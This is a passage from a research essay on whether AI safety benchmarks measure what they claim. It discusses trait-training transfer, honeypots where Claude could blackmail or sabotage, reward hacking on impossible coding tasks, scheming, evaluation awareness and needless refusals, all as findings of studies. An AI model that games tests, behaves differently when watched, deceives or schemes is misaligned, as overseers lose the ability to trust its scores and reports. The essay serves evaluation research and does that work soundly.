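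The questions contribute to the unevenness. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that a model's internal response to a question before harmful training partly predicted how badly it would answer that question afterward. A test's average score therefore depends on how many questions prone to bad answers it includes, and two tests with different mixes of questions could rank the same models differently.

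A profile also needs more data than a single score does. Domingues and colleagues trained each model only once on each dataset. Three of Schreiber and Goldstein's models were significantly misaligned in one training run but not in the other, so some of the differences between profiles may come from chance variation in training.

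## Safety benchmarks when models are trained to behave well

If a little training on bad advice can spoil a model's behaviour on unrelated subjects, training on good behaviour might improve it just as broadly. Several teams tested this in 2026, mainly to find better ways of making models safe. Their results also bear on what safety benchmarks measure, but they are hard to interpret. Rewarding careful answers can also make a model more cautious, more thorough or better at guessing which answers a grader will score highly, any of which can raise its safety score.

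### Fifteen traits in 5% of the data

Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI report the fullest test so far in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*. They used a language model to write conversations that each test one of fifteen "beneficial traits" in one of twelve subject areas. The traits include truthfulness, fairness, openness to correction and planning for what could go wrong. In one conversation, a user wants new firmware on 620 robots, most of them busy, so that their lights will look brighter for an important visitor in 50 minutes. A good answer proposes an alternative to the update, or updates only a few idle robots and states the remaining risk. Each conversation has its own marking criteria, and reinforcement learning rewards answers that meet them.

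The researchers trained two copies of a model from the same starting point with the same amount of computation. They trained the baseline on a standard mixture of reinforcement learning tasks. For the other copy, they replaced 5% of that mixture with the new conversations. The baseline scored 40.6 out of 100 on fresh conversations of the same kind, covering seven of the traits, and the other copy scored 60.7.

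They then ran both copies on 53 other evaluations, some public and some internal to OpenAI. These included MASK, MACHIAVELLI and tests of reward hacking, scheming and medical advice. The trait-trained copy did better on 44 of them, and the average difference over all 53 was 9.1 points. After a correction for the number of tests, 30 of the gains and 3 of the losses were statistically significant.

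The error bars reflect variation among sampled answers but not among training runs. Every comparison also uses the same baseline, so a baseline run that did badly by chance would have made every other copy look good.

### Changing the subject and the reward

Some of the gains could have come from practice with health topics, which appear in both the training conversations and several of the evaluations. Jagadeesh and colleagues therefore trained another copy of the model without the health or science conversations. That copy still beat the baseline on the four medical and mental-health tests for which they plot its results.

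They also tried the reverse, giving a copy only health conversations in its 5%. This copy beat the baseline on 17 of 19 evaluations outside health, with 14 significant gains, one significant loss and an average change of 11.3 points. On coding tasks that a model can pass only by cheating, its score for not cheating rose from 13.6 to 40.0. In a blog post about the study, Jagadeesh and colleagues write that this transfer from health initially surprised them and partly inspired the work.

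The health-only result is good evidence that the effect transfers across subjects, but weaker evidence that it transfers across traits. Training on medical conversations can reward admitting ignorance, accepting correction and weighing risks, and each of these habits might help with a different evaluation. To find out whether honesty and fairness, for example, have anything in common, an experimenter would have to train a model on one and measure the other. The study has no such run, so its source task always combines several traits.

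Another copy of the model was trained on the original conversations, but with a reward for general helpfulness and following instructions. This is the closest the study comes to matched control training. On ten evaluations, this copy showed no significant gain over the baseline, while the trait reward had produced significant gains on seven. Training on such conversations is therefore not enough to produce the gains, and the reward matters. The control also makes it less likely that the baseline scored low by chance, because this second copy without the trait reward scored about the same.

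But the control does not cover everything the special reward could have taught. The marking criteria favour answers that state their uncertainty and name the risks, and graders on other tests may also reward that style. Half of the ten evaluations concern health or emotional support, and none concerns cheating on coding tasks, where some of the largest gains occurred.

### Refusals and deception

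The trait-trained copy refused more often. On the alignment evaluations, refusals rose from 13.2% to 23.9% of answers, and in everyday conversations from 1.5% to 2.7%. To check whether this explained the gains, the researchers compared the two copies only on questions that neither had refused. The trait-trained copy still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations, by an average of 11.0 points. Some of the results were:

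| Evaluation | Refusals, baseline | Refusals, trait-trained | Change in score where neither refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| The seven trained traits (average) | 2.9% | 5.2% | +19.9 |
| Not cheating on impossible coding tasks | 3.4% | 1.7% | +21.8 |
| Not encouraging emotional reliance | 7.0% | 40.0% | +12.6 |
| Medical questions | 0.7% | 8.5% | +7.8 |
| Deceptive tool use | 14.5% | 30.6% | +7.2 |
| Following OpenAI's rules for model behaviour | 13.5% | 24.1% | +1.6 |
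| Deception about images and other media | 8.3% | 15.9% | +1.1 |
| Anti-scheming | 27.3% | 37.4% | +0.2 |
| Deception in written reasoning | 11.5% | 17.7% | −0.3 |

Seven of the 20 evaluations test traits that the copy was trained on. The other 13 improved by only 6.1 points on average. The coding result is the clearest gain that refusals cannot explain, because refusals fell. But the average gain on the four tests of deception and scheming was about two points.

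Two of those four tests, anti-scheming and deceptive tool use, come from *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen and colleagues, 2025). Jagadeesh and colleagues cite that work as evidence that a model can appear well behaved while pursuing bad goals, for instance by deliberately underperforming. They had not trained their model for good behaviour with tools, yet its rate of misbehaviour fell from 91.3% to 67.8% on deceptive tool use and from 68.0% to 39.4% on anti-scheming. These rates come from a separate analysis and do not match the table exactly, but the table suggests that much of the improvement came from declining the task.

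Whether refusing counts as better behaviour depends on the construct being measured. Refusing to mislead someone can be honest, but refusing a task doesn't show whether the model would have schemed while doing it. The table's comparison could also understate the change because it excludes refused questions, which may have been the ones where the baseline was most likely to misbehave.

The coding gain is less clear in the separate analysis, where the rates of misbehaviour on impossible coding tasks hardly differed, at 49.7% and 47.3%. The two analyses may have used different versions of the tasks or counted cheating differently. Either way, the largest gain among the untrained evaluations in the table seems to depend on a detail of the scoring.

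### Tests that look like real use

A model might also do better because it has learned to recognise tests. Sixteen of the 53 evaluations use data from real conversations with OpenAI's products, which a model should find harder to distinguish from ordinary use. The trait-trained copy did better on 14 of them, so the improvement extends beyond artificial prompts.

The average gain on these sixteen was 3.6 points, which implies about 11.5 points on the other 37. If the models recognized tests, that would produce a difference in this direction. But artificial tests often use extreme situations in which the baseline does badly, so they may leave more room to improve. Comparing the gains on artificial and real prompts with similar baseline scores would help separate the two explanations. Jagadeesh and colleagues accept that recognition may have contributed.

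### Weak correlations and broad gains

Before the training experiment, the researchers looked for a common factor in the usual way, by analyzing the scores of 13 OpenAI models on 33 alignment evaluations. The average rank correlation between two evaluations was 0.107. When they shuffled the scores at random, the average nearly always fell between −0.019 and 0.029, so the evaluations are related, but only weakly. The first principal component explained 28.2% of the variance, compared with 15.3% to 20.8% in shuffled data. Petrova and Burden had found a much stronger common factor with models from several developers.

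Weak correlations might seem to conflict with gains on 44 of 53 evaluations, but a simple model shows how both can occur. Suppose each evaluation's score is the sum of a trait that all the evaluations share and a part specific to that evaluation. Among existing models, the shared trait has a standard deviation of 3.5 points and each specific part has one of 10. The correlation between two evaluations is then

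3.5² / (3.5² + 10²) ≈ 0.11

which is about what the researchers found. Now suppose training raises the shared trait by 9 points. Every evaluation rises by 9 points, even though the correlations were so low. The correlation reflects how much existing models happen to differ in the trait, and the gain reflects how far training moves it. Models from one developer, with similar training, may well differ little in it.

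Scores on EvilGenie and School of Reward Hacks, two tests meant to detect reward hacking, were not strongly correlated across the 13 models. Yet trait training improved scores on both School of Reward Hacks and a variant of EvilGenie.

A second explanation fits equally well and doesn't require a shared trait. Training on fifteen traits could strengthen fifteen separate habits, each of which helps with a few evaluations. Together they would produce broad gains, but the correlations would be weak because the habits are unrelated.

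If there is one shared trait, the evaluations that depend on it most should gain most from training. The trait score allows a rough check, since its correlation with the other evaluations averaged 0.25, higher than a typical evaluation's. The paper gives its correlations with OpenAI's factuality test (0.85), DeceptionBench (0.84) and the test of following OpenAI's rules (0.76). DeceptionBench improved, but the paper shows the gain only in a plot, without a figure. The rules test gained only 1.6 points where neither copy refused, well below the average of 6.1 for untrained evaluations. This one clear case goes against the prediction, though a single evaluation can't settle the question. Plotting all the gains against all the correlations would be a much better test, and the researchers have most of the data for it.

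### Science and coding scores rose too

Jagadeesh and colleagues also ran four tests that the training was not supposed to improve:

| Test | Baseline | Trait-trained | Change in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 71.5% | 76.2% | +4.7 (2.2 to 7.1) |
| HMMT (competition maths) | 66.2% | 71.0% | +4.8 (−1.1 to 10.7) |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 23.4% | 30.5% | +7.1 (4.8 to 9.4) |
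| Following instructions | 16.4% | 17.6% | +1.2 (−3.5 to 5.9) |

They present these results as evidence that the training does not harm a model's abilities, which is useful to developers. The results also make it harder to tell which constructs the evaluations measure. If the training had changed only alignment, the science score should have stayed the same, but it rose by more than the average gain on the evaluations built from real conversations.

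These differences could have several causes. A model that has learned to check its assumptions may get more physics questions right, and a model that cheats less on tests may repair more software. Some of the fifteen traits, such as "dense usefulness" (packing practical value into a short answer), are close to plain competence. The differences could also be chance variation between two training runs.

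General ability seems to play some part in the alignment scores. When the researchers controlled for it, the average correlation between evaluations fell from 0.107 to 0.063. A slight increase in ability is very unlikely to explain the health-only copy's 26-point gain on impossible coding tasks, which test whether a model cheats, but it could easily account for a few points on a test of medical knowledge. The paper gives ability scores only for the baseline and the main trait-trained copy. Running the same four ability tests on the copy with the helpfulness reward would show whether the special reward was responsible for the gains.

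### One good character, or a good sense of the grader?

The researchers recognise that their evaluations may be closer to the training than they look. A test of deception in written reasoning and a test of cheating at code could both depend on a tendency towards honesty. They treat this possibility as both a caveat and "part of the central hypothesis", which is that a few underlying tendencies govern many kinds of aligned behaviour. On this view, the training strengthens a helpful character that the model can already play, much as training on bad advice seems to strengthen a nasty one in emergent misalignment.

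The hypothesis is plausible, and the transfer from health to code supports it better than correlations could. But both the hypothesis and its main rivals predict that nearly everything on the list should improve. The researchers did not name in advance any alignment evaluation that should stay the same, so broad improvement cannot distinguish honesty from general carefulness.

Another rival explanation is that the model has become better at working out what graders reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) describes an agent trained in a video game where the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learned to run to the right instead of looking for the coin. Similarly, a model rewarded for candour might learn to be candid, or it might learn to give graders what they seem to want. Either would do well on dozens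 of graded evaluations. The helpfulness control is some evidence against this explanation, since that copy also learned to please a grader and did not improve, but its grader rewarded different things.

### Good behaviour under pressure

A lasting change in character should be harder to undo than a habit of answering in a certain style. Jagadeesh and colleagues first tested this by starting conversations with instructions to act as a bad medical adviser. Across five health evaluations, the baseline model's average score fell from 39.5 to 14.4, while the trait-trained copy's fell from 45.5 to about 33.6. Instructions to be a careful medical adviser raised both scores by about nine points, so the trait-trained copy still responded to instructions.

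They also fine-tuned models on bad medical advice. For this experiment they compared the trait-trained copy with the model as it was before any reinforcement learning. The scores fell by these amounts:

| Evaluation | Model before reinforcement learning | Trait-trained copy |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 35 | 31 |
| HealthBench Professional | 30 | 21 |
| Following OpenAI's rules | 27 | 16 |
| General misalignment | 36 | 8 |
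| Alignment questions | 46 | 7 |

Both models learned to give bad medical advice, but the behavior spread to other subjects far more in one than in the other. A team that started from the first model would conclude that medical advice and the alignment questions have much in common, while a team that started from the second would find only a weak link using the same evaluations.

The researchers note that this comparison cannot show that the trait conversations in particular made the model's behaviour hard to dislodge. Ordinary reinforcement learning might do so just as well, and they would have needed the standard baseline, which they did not use here, to find out.

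### Practising for the test

Anthropic's researchers had a simpler problem. Some Claude models misbehaved in honeypots, which are test scenarios that offer the model a tempting way to do wrong. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, used three of them, in which the model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. They fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on several kinds of data and measured how often it took the bait:

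| Training data | Size in tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar scenarios in which the model behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| The same kind of scenarios, with the model explaining its ethical reasons | 30 million | about 3% |
| A larger set of the previous kind | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

In the honeypot tests, the model faces a dilemma and acts by itself with software tools. Training on close copies of these tests improved the results, at least when the training answers gave reasons, but it did not reduce misbehaviour on a separate automated audit that covers a much wider range of situations. Training on conversations in which the user has the dilemma and the model only gives advice also improved the honeypot results, and it gave the best overall result on the audit.

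By Gulliksen's standard for coaching, practice on similar scenarios mostly taught the model to do well on the test, so a low blackmail rate was no longer good evidence of how it would behave elsewhere. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model that had trained on such scenarios, had a blackmail rate near zero but misbehaved in very different situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5. The honeypots may still be useful for testing a model that has never practised on them.

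Kutasov and colleagues also have something like a matched control for the advice data. The last step in making that data was to have Claude rewrite each answer to agree with its constitution, Anthropic's statement of the values it wants the model to have. When they left out this step, misbehaviour was 19%, close to the untrained model's 22%. As in OpenAI's experiment, training on nearly the same conversations had little effect when the answers were ordinary. They think the reasons in the rewritten answers matter more than the recommended actions, but the rewriting may also have changed tone and length.

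Their other experiments show that honeypot scores also depend on the AI's name and the format of the training data. In one scenario, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more when the AI had a name other than Claude. The researchers also added descriptions of software tools to ordinary safety training, without changing the users' requests or giving the model any reason to use the tools. Scores on the honeypots, which do involve tools, then improved somewhat faster. Part of what the honeypots measure is therefore whether a model applies its safety training in an unfamiliar format, which matters for safety but is not the same as having good values.

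### Ten failures in small models

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents look for training methods that would reduce ten failures, including deception, sycophancy and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards). The agents worked on open models with roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters. For each failure, they tried to raise scores on three to five benchmarks without training on the benchmark questions. The researchers tested the resulting models on another benchmark the agents had never seen. For all ten failures, the model trained with the highest-scoring method did better on this held-out benchmark than the original model.

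The researchers chose each held-out benchmark to involve the same mechanism as the benchmarks the agents worked with. For deception, the agents worked with three parts of MASK, and the held-out test was DeceptionBench. A test in which the user tells the model to lie would not have qualified, because lying on instruction and lying under pressure may have different causes. For power-seeking, the held-out test was a set of other games from the same benchmark, which is much nearer transfer. The gains are useful convergent evidence, and the selection rule makes the prediction unusually clear. But the main study did not check whether a method for reducing deception also changed sycophancy or privacy violations, so it provides little evidence about whether the ten failures are distinct.

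Further experiments used only one benchmark at a time, and these are closer to a transfer matrix. One team of agents worked on a test of prompt injection, in which a model has to ignore instructions hidden in the material it is processing. The winning method closed this share of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect one:

| Prompt-injection test | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|
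| Open Prompt Injection (the one the agents worked on) | 70.9% |
| InjecAgent | 69.4% |
| Tensor Trust, hijacking | 2.0% |
| Tensor Trust, extraction | −11.9% |

Chen and colleagues conclude that the method had learned one benchmark's surface features. But scores on InjecAgent improved almost as much as scores on the original benchmark, even though InjecAgent has a different format, in which the model uses tools. Tensor Trust takes its attacks from an online game. "Prompt injection" may therefore cover at least two separate weaknesses, although one winning method is too little evidence to be confident of this.

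Three teams each worked on a different jailbreak benchmark. A typical agent's best method closed 69% of the gap on HarmBench, 24% on JailbreakBench and 79% on StrongREJECT. The researchers then tested each team's winning method on three refusal benchmarks that the team had not worked on. For every team, the average change was at most three points in either direction. This is surprising because chat models had ranked similarly on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench.

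The difference may arise because the researchers rejected any method that made a model refuse too many harmless requests. On HarmBench, the rejected methods closed 80% of the gap on average and the accepted ones only 29%. A general readiness to refuse may be most of what refusal benchmarks share, and the researchers' rule stopped the agents from increasing it, leaving only improvements against particular kinds of attack. Testing the rejected methods on the other benchmarks would check this explanation directly. If it is right, their gains should transfer.

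Refusal also affected tests that have little to do with harmful requests. In a later run, agents tried to reduce ten failures at once in a 32-billion-parameter model, with an AI judge rating long conversations. The average rating for needless refusal, on a scale from 1 to 10, rose from 1.01 before training to 1.87 in the highest-scoring version, which the researchers rejected. That version had closed 65% of the gap on sycophancy and 49% on deception, compared with 17% and 23% for the best version they accepted. A matched control for almost any safety benchmark should therefore hold the refusal rate constant.

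Obedience may be another nuisance factor. In the main study, all ten selected methods lowered scores on IFEval, a test of following harmless instructions such as length limits. The methods selected for prompt injection, deception, jailbreaks, privacy and hallucination lowered them by 9.5 to 12 points. None of these drops failed the researchers' check, but the check used 200 questions and could detect only a drop of roughly 11 to 13 points. A model that follows instructions less reliably will also follow fewer hidden commands and fewer requests to lie, which could explain some of the apparent gain in safety. An experimenter could measure how much by training another copy to follow harmless instructions just as unreliably and running it on the same benchmarks.

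## Transfer and scores compared: repeatability, cost and a workable study design

As evidence of what a benchmark measures, patterns in many models' scores and transfer from training have different weaknesses:

| Criterion | Patterns in the scores of many models | Transfer from training |
|---|---|---|
| Repeatability | Fair. Anyone can reanalyse the same scores, but the factors depend on which models and tests the sample includes. | Poor with one training run, better with several. The random seed, training data and base model can each change the result. |
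| Exposure to nuisance factors | High, because model size and developers' shared methods affect many scores at once. | High without a control, because training also changes format and caution. Much lower with a good one. |
| Cost | Low, because researchers can often reuse published scores. | Higher, because every source task needs several training runs and every trained copy needs testing. |
| Access to weights | Unnecessary, because the models' answers are enough. | Necessary, unless the developer offers a fine-tuning service. |
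| Whether the result holds for other models | It covers the whole sample, but may fail when developers change how they train. | It directly covers only the models trained, and some effects appear in one model and not in another. |
| Ease of gaming | Easy. A developer can train for one benchmark or publish only good scores. | Harder for a developer if outsiders do the training, but a researcher can pick a weak control or a convenient stopping point. |

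Transfer is clearly better than scores only at dealing with nuisance factors, and only when the controls are as careful as OpenAI's helpfulness reward or the active control groups in human trials. This advantage matters a great deal because a sample of released models will rarely contain two that differ only in honesty. But it is of little use if the result changes each time someone repeats the training.

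### Safety scores after fine-tuning

In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) repeated the same training to see how much the results varied. They fine-tuned two small models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B, on each of two sets of harmless general instructions. They trained each combination five times, changing only the random seed, which controls chance details of the training. After each pass through the data, they gave the model 440 unsafe requests from SORRY-Bench and recorded the share it fulfilled.

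In the most extreme case, a Llama model fulfilled 73% or 82% of the requests depending on the seed. Some of that difference came from randomness in generating the answers, since even repeated tests of one trained model gave different scores. Fine-tuning made the models substantially more harmful in all four combinations, so the direction of this large effect was repeatable. The direction of smaller effects was not repeatable. For example, sampling answers more randomly made the Llama models slightly more harmful on average, but a researcher with one trained copy could easily have found the opposite.

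A range of nine points among five runs suggests a standard deviation of about four points. The difference between one trained copy and one control copy would then have a standard error of between five and six points, so a true transfer of five points would be hard to distinguish from noise. With five copies of each, the standard error would fall to about 2.5 points, and the same transfer would be only just detectable.

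Fraser and colleagues also trained Llama on its own answers to the same questions. This did much less damage, so most of the damage came from the new content or style of the answers, not from fine-tuning itself. In transfer experiments, the model could likewise draft the answers for both the source task and the control, to reduce unintended changes.

Results from fine-tuning through a company's service are harder to interpret. GPT-4o-mini became safer after the same kind of training, and the researchers suspect that OpenAI had added its own safeguards. OpenAI also flagged the researchers' account for political campaigning, probably because SORRY-Bench includes requests for political persuasion, and the researchers had to drop ten questions.

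In a later study from the same group, *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) trained four small chat models on five harmless datasets. Two of the datasets, ARC and BoolQ, require single-letter or single-word answers. After training on them, the Qwen models often gave one-character replies to safety questions too. Llama Guard, an automated judge, labelled many of these meaningless replies unsafe. For the version of the smaller Qwen model that did best on ARC, the share of replies judged unsafe rose from 27% before training to 49% after. Because the judge counted meaningless replies as unsafe, this rise doesn't show that training on ARC's school science questions made the model more dangerous.

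The choice of benchmark could also reverse a conclusion. After training on GSM8K's maths problems, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model looked safer than the original on SORRY-Bench but less safe on BeaverTails-Intent, a set of 500 requests with clearly harmful intent. In the version with the best maths accuracy, unsafe answers across the study's four benchmarks rose from 5.1% to 6.9%. That is about 33 more out of 1,840, so the reversal may depend on only a few answers.

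Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend measuring the perplexity of a model's answers whenever testers score its safety, since incoherent text tends to have high perplexity. This takes little compute and would catch the one-letter replies. It would not fix the more general sensitivity to training data that moved one model's MATH500 score by over 16 points.

### Ordinary scores are unstable too

Comparing finished models avoids the randomness of training, but scores still depend on how the tester asks and marks the questions. According to *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*, the American, British and Singaporean AI safety institutes tested the same model on GSM8K and got different results. They traced the difference to how their programs extracted answers and to their limits on answer length.

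That post is an early account of a study that Gringras (2026) describes in full in *Safety Under Scaffolding*. Gringras preregistered the main predictions and analyses, then ran six models on four safety benchmarks in four configurations, collecting 62,808 responses and analysing 60,112. In one configuration, the model answered directly. The other three used a scaffold, a program that calls the model and handles its answers. One scaffold gave the model simple tools, and another had a second copy of the model criticise its answer. The third, called map-reduce, split each question into parts, had the model answer each separately and combined the results.

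The average safety score fell by 0.8 points with each of the first two scaffolds and by 7.3 points with map-reduce. Much of the larger fall may have occurred because the map-reduce program usually dropped the answer options when it split a multiple-choice question. The averages also hide large differences between models. On sycophancy, map-reduce lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8, while the average hardly changed.

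Gringras then gave five models the same questions with and without answer options:

| Test | Multiple-choice score | Open-ended score | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 |
| TruthfulQA | 79.3% | 85.0% | +5.7 |
| BBQ (social bias) | 94.3% | 99.2% | +4.8 |
| Facts about AI models | 77.0% | 76.0% | −1.0 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 85.4% | 76.2% | −9.2 |

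A program extracted the multiple-choice answers and a language model judged the open-ended ones, so the differences combine the effects of format and marking. A generally lenient judge would not have lowered the MMLU score, but the judge could have been lenient about sycophancy in particular. The format also changed which model looked least sycophantic, from GPT-5.2 with answer options to Opus 4.6 without them.

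The way answers are marked can greatly change the results. The early version gives the multiple-choice score on BBQ as 83.0%, which put it 16.2 points from the open-ended score instead of the revised 4.8. The open-ended score is the same in both versions, so the revision probably changed how the program read multiple-choice answers. Gringras also found that marking refusals by keywords would have created, reversed or exaggerated four of five exploratory findings. Registering an analysis in advance does not solve this problem. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), a registered effect appeared under the scoring method the researchers had named, but disappeared when they checked the answers against ground truth.

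Gringras also estimated how well an average of the four benchmarks would distinguish safer models from less safe ones under other conditions. On a scale where 0 is useless and 1 is perfect, the estimate was 0.251, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.879. With so few models and benchmarks, the average could be useless or quite good. Factor analyses of safety scores start from numbers like these, and adding more models will not help if all the scores share a marking error.

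### When the model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from real use. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured it in *EvalDetectBench* by showing 12 models records of 413 test sessions and 333 real ones and asking which were tests. Given one record of each kind, the weakest models would rate the test as more test-like about 76% of the time, and the strongest, Claude Opus 4.6, about 89%, compared with 50% for guessing. The newest model from each of three large developers did best in its family. Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models have gone from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American ones within months.

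Even this measurement depends partly on which model produced the record. Six models judged records of real sessions from all six, and each rated Claude Opus 4.5's as the most like real use. The identity of the model in the record explained 11% of the variation in their judgements. Li and colleagues developed a partial correction for this.

Models' statements are also a poor guide to whether they recognise a test. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites tests in which Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor, but mentioned being tested in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%. Anthropic therefore also looks at internal signals. According to cheema, these signals showed test awareness shaping a choice in 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, compared with 32% for Opus 5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 36% for Opus 5.5.

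A model that recognises a test does not necessarily behave better in it. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models' decisions in OpenAI's agent safety tests with comparable decisions in real use. All six did worse in the tests, and the gap was largest for the models that most often misstated the test's purpose. Telling a model it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the true objective changed its score substantially, and telling it a false objective changed the score in the opposite direction.

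Fable 5.2 cheated less after peralice added one line about a benchmark, which seems to conflict with this. But the line also said that the benchmark measured agent behaviour, so it may have worked as a hint about the objective. Fable 5.2 also cheated very little on most of peralice's purpose-built traps, yet it exploited flaws in an ordinary programming task that was not designed as a trap. A low cheating rate on recognisable traps is therefore weak evidence of general honesty.

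Training may teach a model to recognise tests because much of training resembles testing. The model gets an artificial task, a grader marks the answer, and the model gets a higher reward if it infers how the grader scores answers. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that Claude Sonnet 4.5's mentions of tests rose from 20% to 80% of cases during training. They also cite work on o3 in which reasoning about the grader emerged from reinforcement learning on capabilities alone. The Sonnet figures could partly reflect a growing tendency to mention tests rather than a better ability to recognise them, but the o3 result suggests that safety training isn't necessary for the effect.

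Test recognition is a serious problem for transfer experiments. A model trained on sycophancy scenarios might learn that a user who loudly states an opinion signals a sycophancy test. Its scores would then improve on every test with such a user, in any format, which would look like strong convergent evidence even though the model still flattered real people.

### Disabling part of a model

A third kind of check is to damage a model and see which scores fall. Kim, Shim and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Profiling*, chose ten abilities, including deductive reasoning, recall of a given text and reasoning about time. For each, they had a language model write 2,000 multiple-choice questions. They used these to estimate how much each weight in a model contributed to the ability, by multiplying the weight by the slope of the model's error with respect to it. They then set the top 1.024% of one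 class of weights to zero and ran ten ordinary benchmarks. The ability's impact on a benchmark is

(original score − score after damage) / (original score − score from guessing)

A value near 1 means the benchmark depends heavily on the ability, and a value near 0 means it hardly does. LogiQA, a test of logical reasoning, depended more on reasoning about time and everyday causes than on deduction.

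Removing weights, like training, may affect more than the intended ability, or may not change that ability enough. Removing a Llama model's weights for quantitative reasoning lowered its GSM8K score only from 77.3% to 74.2%, an impact of 0.04. The model probably still had most of that ability, though it is also possible that grade-school maths problems need little quantitative reasoning. When Kim and colleagues instead removed weights from all parts of the model, the score fell to 9.0%, but the model also stopped writing coherent text. Zeroing the same number of randomly chosen weights would help show how much of each fall comes from general damage.

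The evidence that the profiles hold across models is also weak. Kim and colleagues compared three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, using a similarity measure that runs from 0 to 1. The average was 0.64, and they treat anything above 0.5 as broad agreement. But two profiles of ten random numbers, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, would usually score above 0.8 by their formula.

Still, profiling one model takes only a few GPU-hours, according to Kim and colleagues. Even if their figure of 25 minutes on eight GPUs covers only one ability, all ten would take about 33 GPU-hours. None of their ten benchmarks concerns safety, and a version for sycophancy would need questions that isolate sycophancy, which was the original problem. The method may be more useful for checking whether a safety score depends on an unrelated ability, such as remembering details of the prompt.

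### A study of one sycophancy benchmark

Sycophancy is a good subject for a transfer study because it is easy to doubt that the benchmark measures it. Gringras first registered 500 multiple-choice questions as a sycophancy test, then realised that they asked for facts about AI models, such as whether a model uses self-attention. The replacement questions ask for opinions after a user has expressed a strong view, and a model passes by choosing an answer that contradicts the user. The five models with usable data passed between 11% and 49% of the time. A model that always contradicted the user would score 100%, and on questions with two options, a model that answered at random would pass 50% of the time, more than any of the five.

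A study of whether these questions measure sycophancy could use five tests:

- the benchmark itself
- a pushback test, in which the model gives a correct answer, the user objects without a reason, and the model passes if it keeps its answer
- a feedback test, in which a user proudly presents work with a known flaw, and the model passes if its written comments mention the flaw
- a multiple-choice knowledge test with no user opinions
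- a correction test, in which the user is right and the model should agree

The last two tests are the discriminant targets. The knowledge test would show whether the model's skill with multiple-choice questions had changed or its answers had drifted towards random, and the correction test would show whether the model had merely become contrary.

The benchmark, the pushback test and the feedback test each need training data made from new questions. For the benchmark, the experimenter could put each question to two imaginary users with opposite views and train the model to give both the same answer. The matched control would use the same questions and answers, but replace the user's view with an irrelevant personal detail of the same length. The answers' length, layout and balance of letters would then be identical in both sets. Similarly, the pushback control could replace the objection with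 a neutral follow-up question, and the feedback control could leave out any sign of pride in the work. Controls this similar to the training data may slightly understate the transfer.

A study with three source tasks, a trained and a control version of each, five seeds and three open models from different developers would need 3 × 2 × 5 × 3 = 90 training runs. Including the three original models, there would be 93 models to test, and five tests of 1,000 questions each would produce 465,000 answers, more than seven times as many as Gringras collected. Fraser and colleagues paid $17.42 or $37.95 for each run on GPT-4o-mini, depending on the dataset. At those prices, 90 runs would cost between about $1,600 and $3,400, so generating and marking the answers may well cost more than the training. A team with less money could start with one model and 30 runs, but it would not learn whether the result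 holds for other models.

Before training, the team should publish its predictions, its marking rules and when training will stop. It should also check the automated judge against human labels on a sample from every test. Transfer could count as present if the average gain over the control is at least five points, the 95% interval excludes zero and all three models change in the same direction. A discriminant target could count as unchanged if the 90% interval for its difference from the control lies within five points of zero. If scores vary between seeds by about four points, as in Fraser and colleagues' worst case, the average over three models would have a standard error of about 1.5 points. A target that truly did not change would then pass more than 90% of the time, provided the models respond similarly.

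The main possible results would bear on the benchmark's claim as follows:

| Result | Effect on the claim that the benchmark measures sycophancy |
|---|---|
| Transfer occurs in both directions between the benchmark and each of the other two sycophancy tests, and the discriminant targets do not change. | Supports it. |
| Pushback and feedback training raise the benchmark score, but benchmark training raises neither of the other two. | Supports it in part. The benchmark responds when sycophancy falls, but practising on it mostly teaches a trick. |
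| Pushback and feedback training improve each other's tests but not the benchmark. | Weakens it. The training changed something that the other two tests share and the benchmark misses. |
| All three sycophancy scores rise, but the model agrees less with users who are right. | Weakens it. The tests may be measuring contrariness. |
| The benchmark score rises and the knowledge score changes too. | Leaves it open until the team repeats the benchmark without answer options. |
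| No training improves any test but its own. | Leaves it open. Sycophancy may be several separate habits, or the training may have been too narrow. |
| A source task does not improve even its own test. | Leaves it open, because that training did not work. |
| The models disagree. | Leaves it open in general, though it may hold for some of them. |

Training on the pushback and feedback tests is more important than training on the benchmark, which may raise the benchmark score only by teaching the model how to answer such questions. If pushback training also improves the feedback test score, it has probably changed something broader than how the model handles one format, and the team can then check whether the benchmark score changes too.

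The remaining risk is that the model has learned to recognize sycophancy tests. The team can check this without more training by telling the control copies before each test that it measures sycophancy. If this raises their scores about as much as the training did, the training may have taught the models little more than what the tests were for. The team should also rewrite some questions to resemble real conversations, with the user's opinion mentioned only in passing, and see whether the gains remain.
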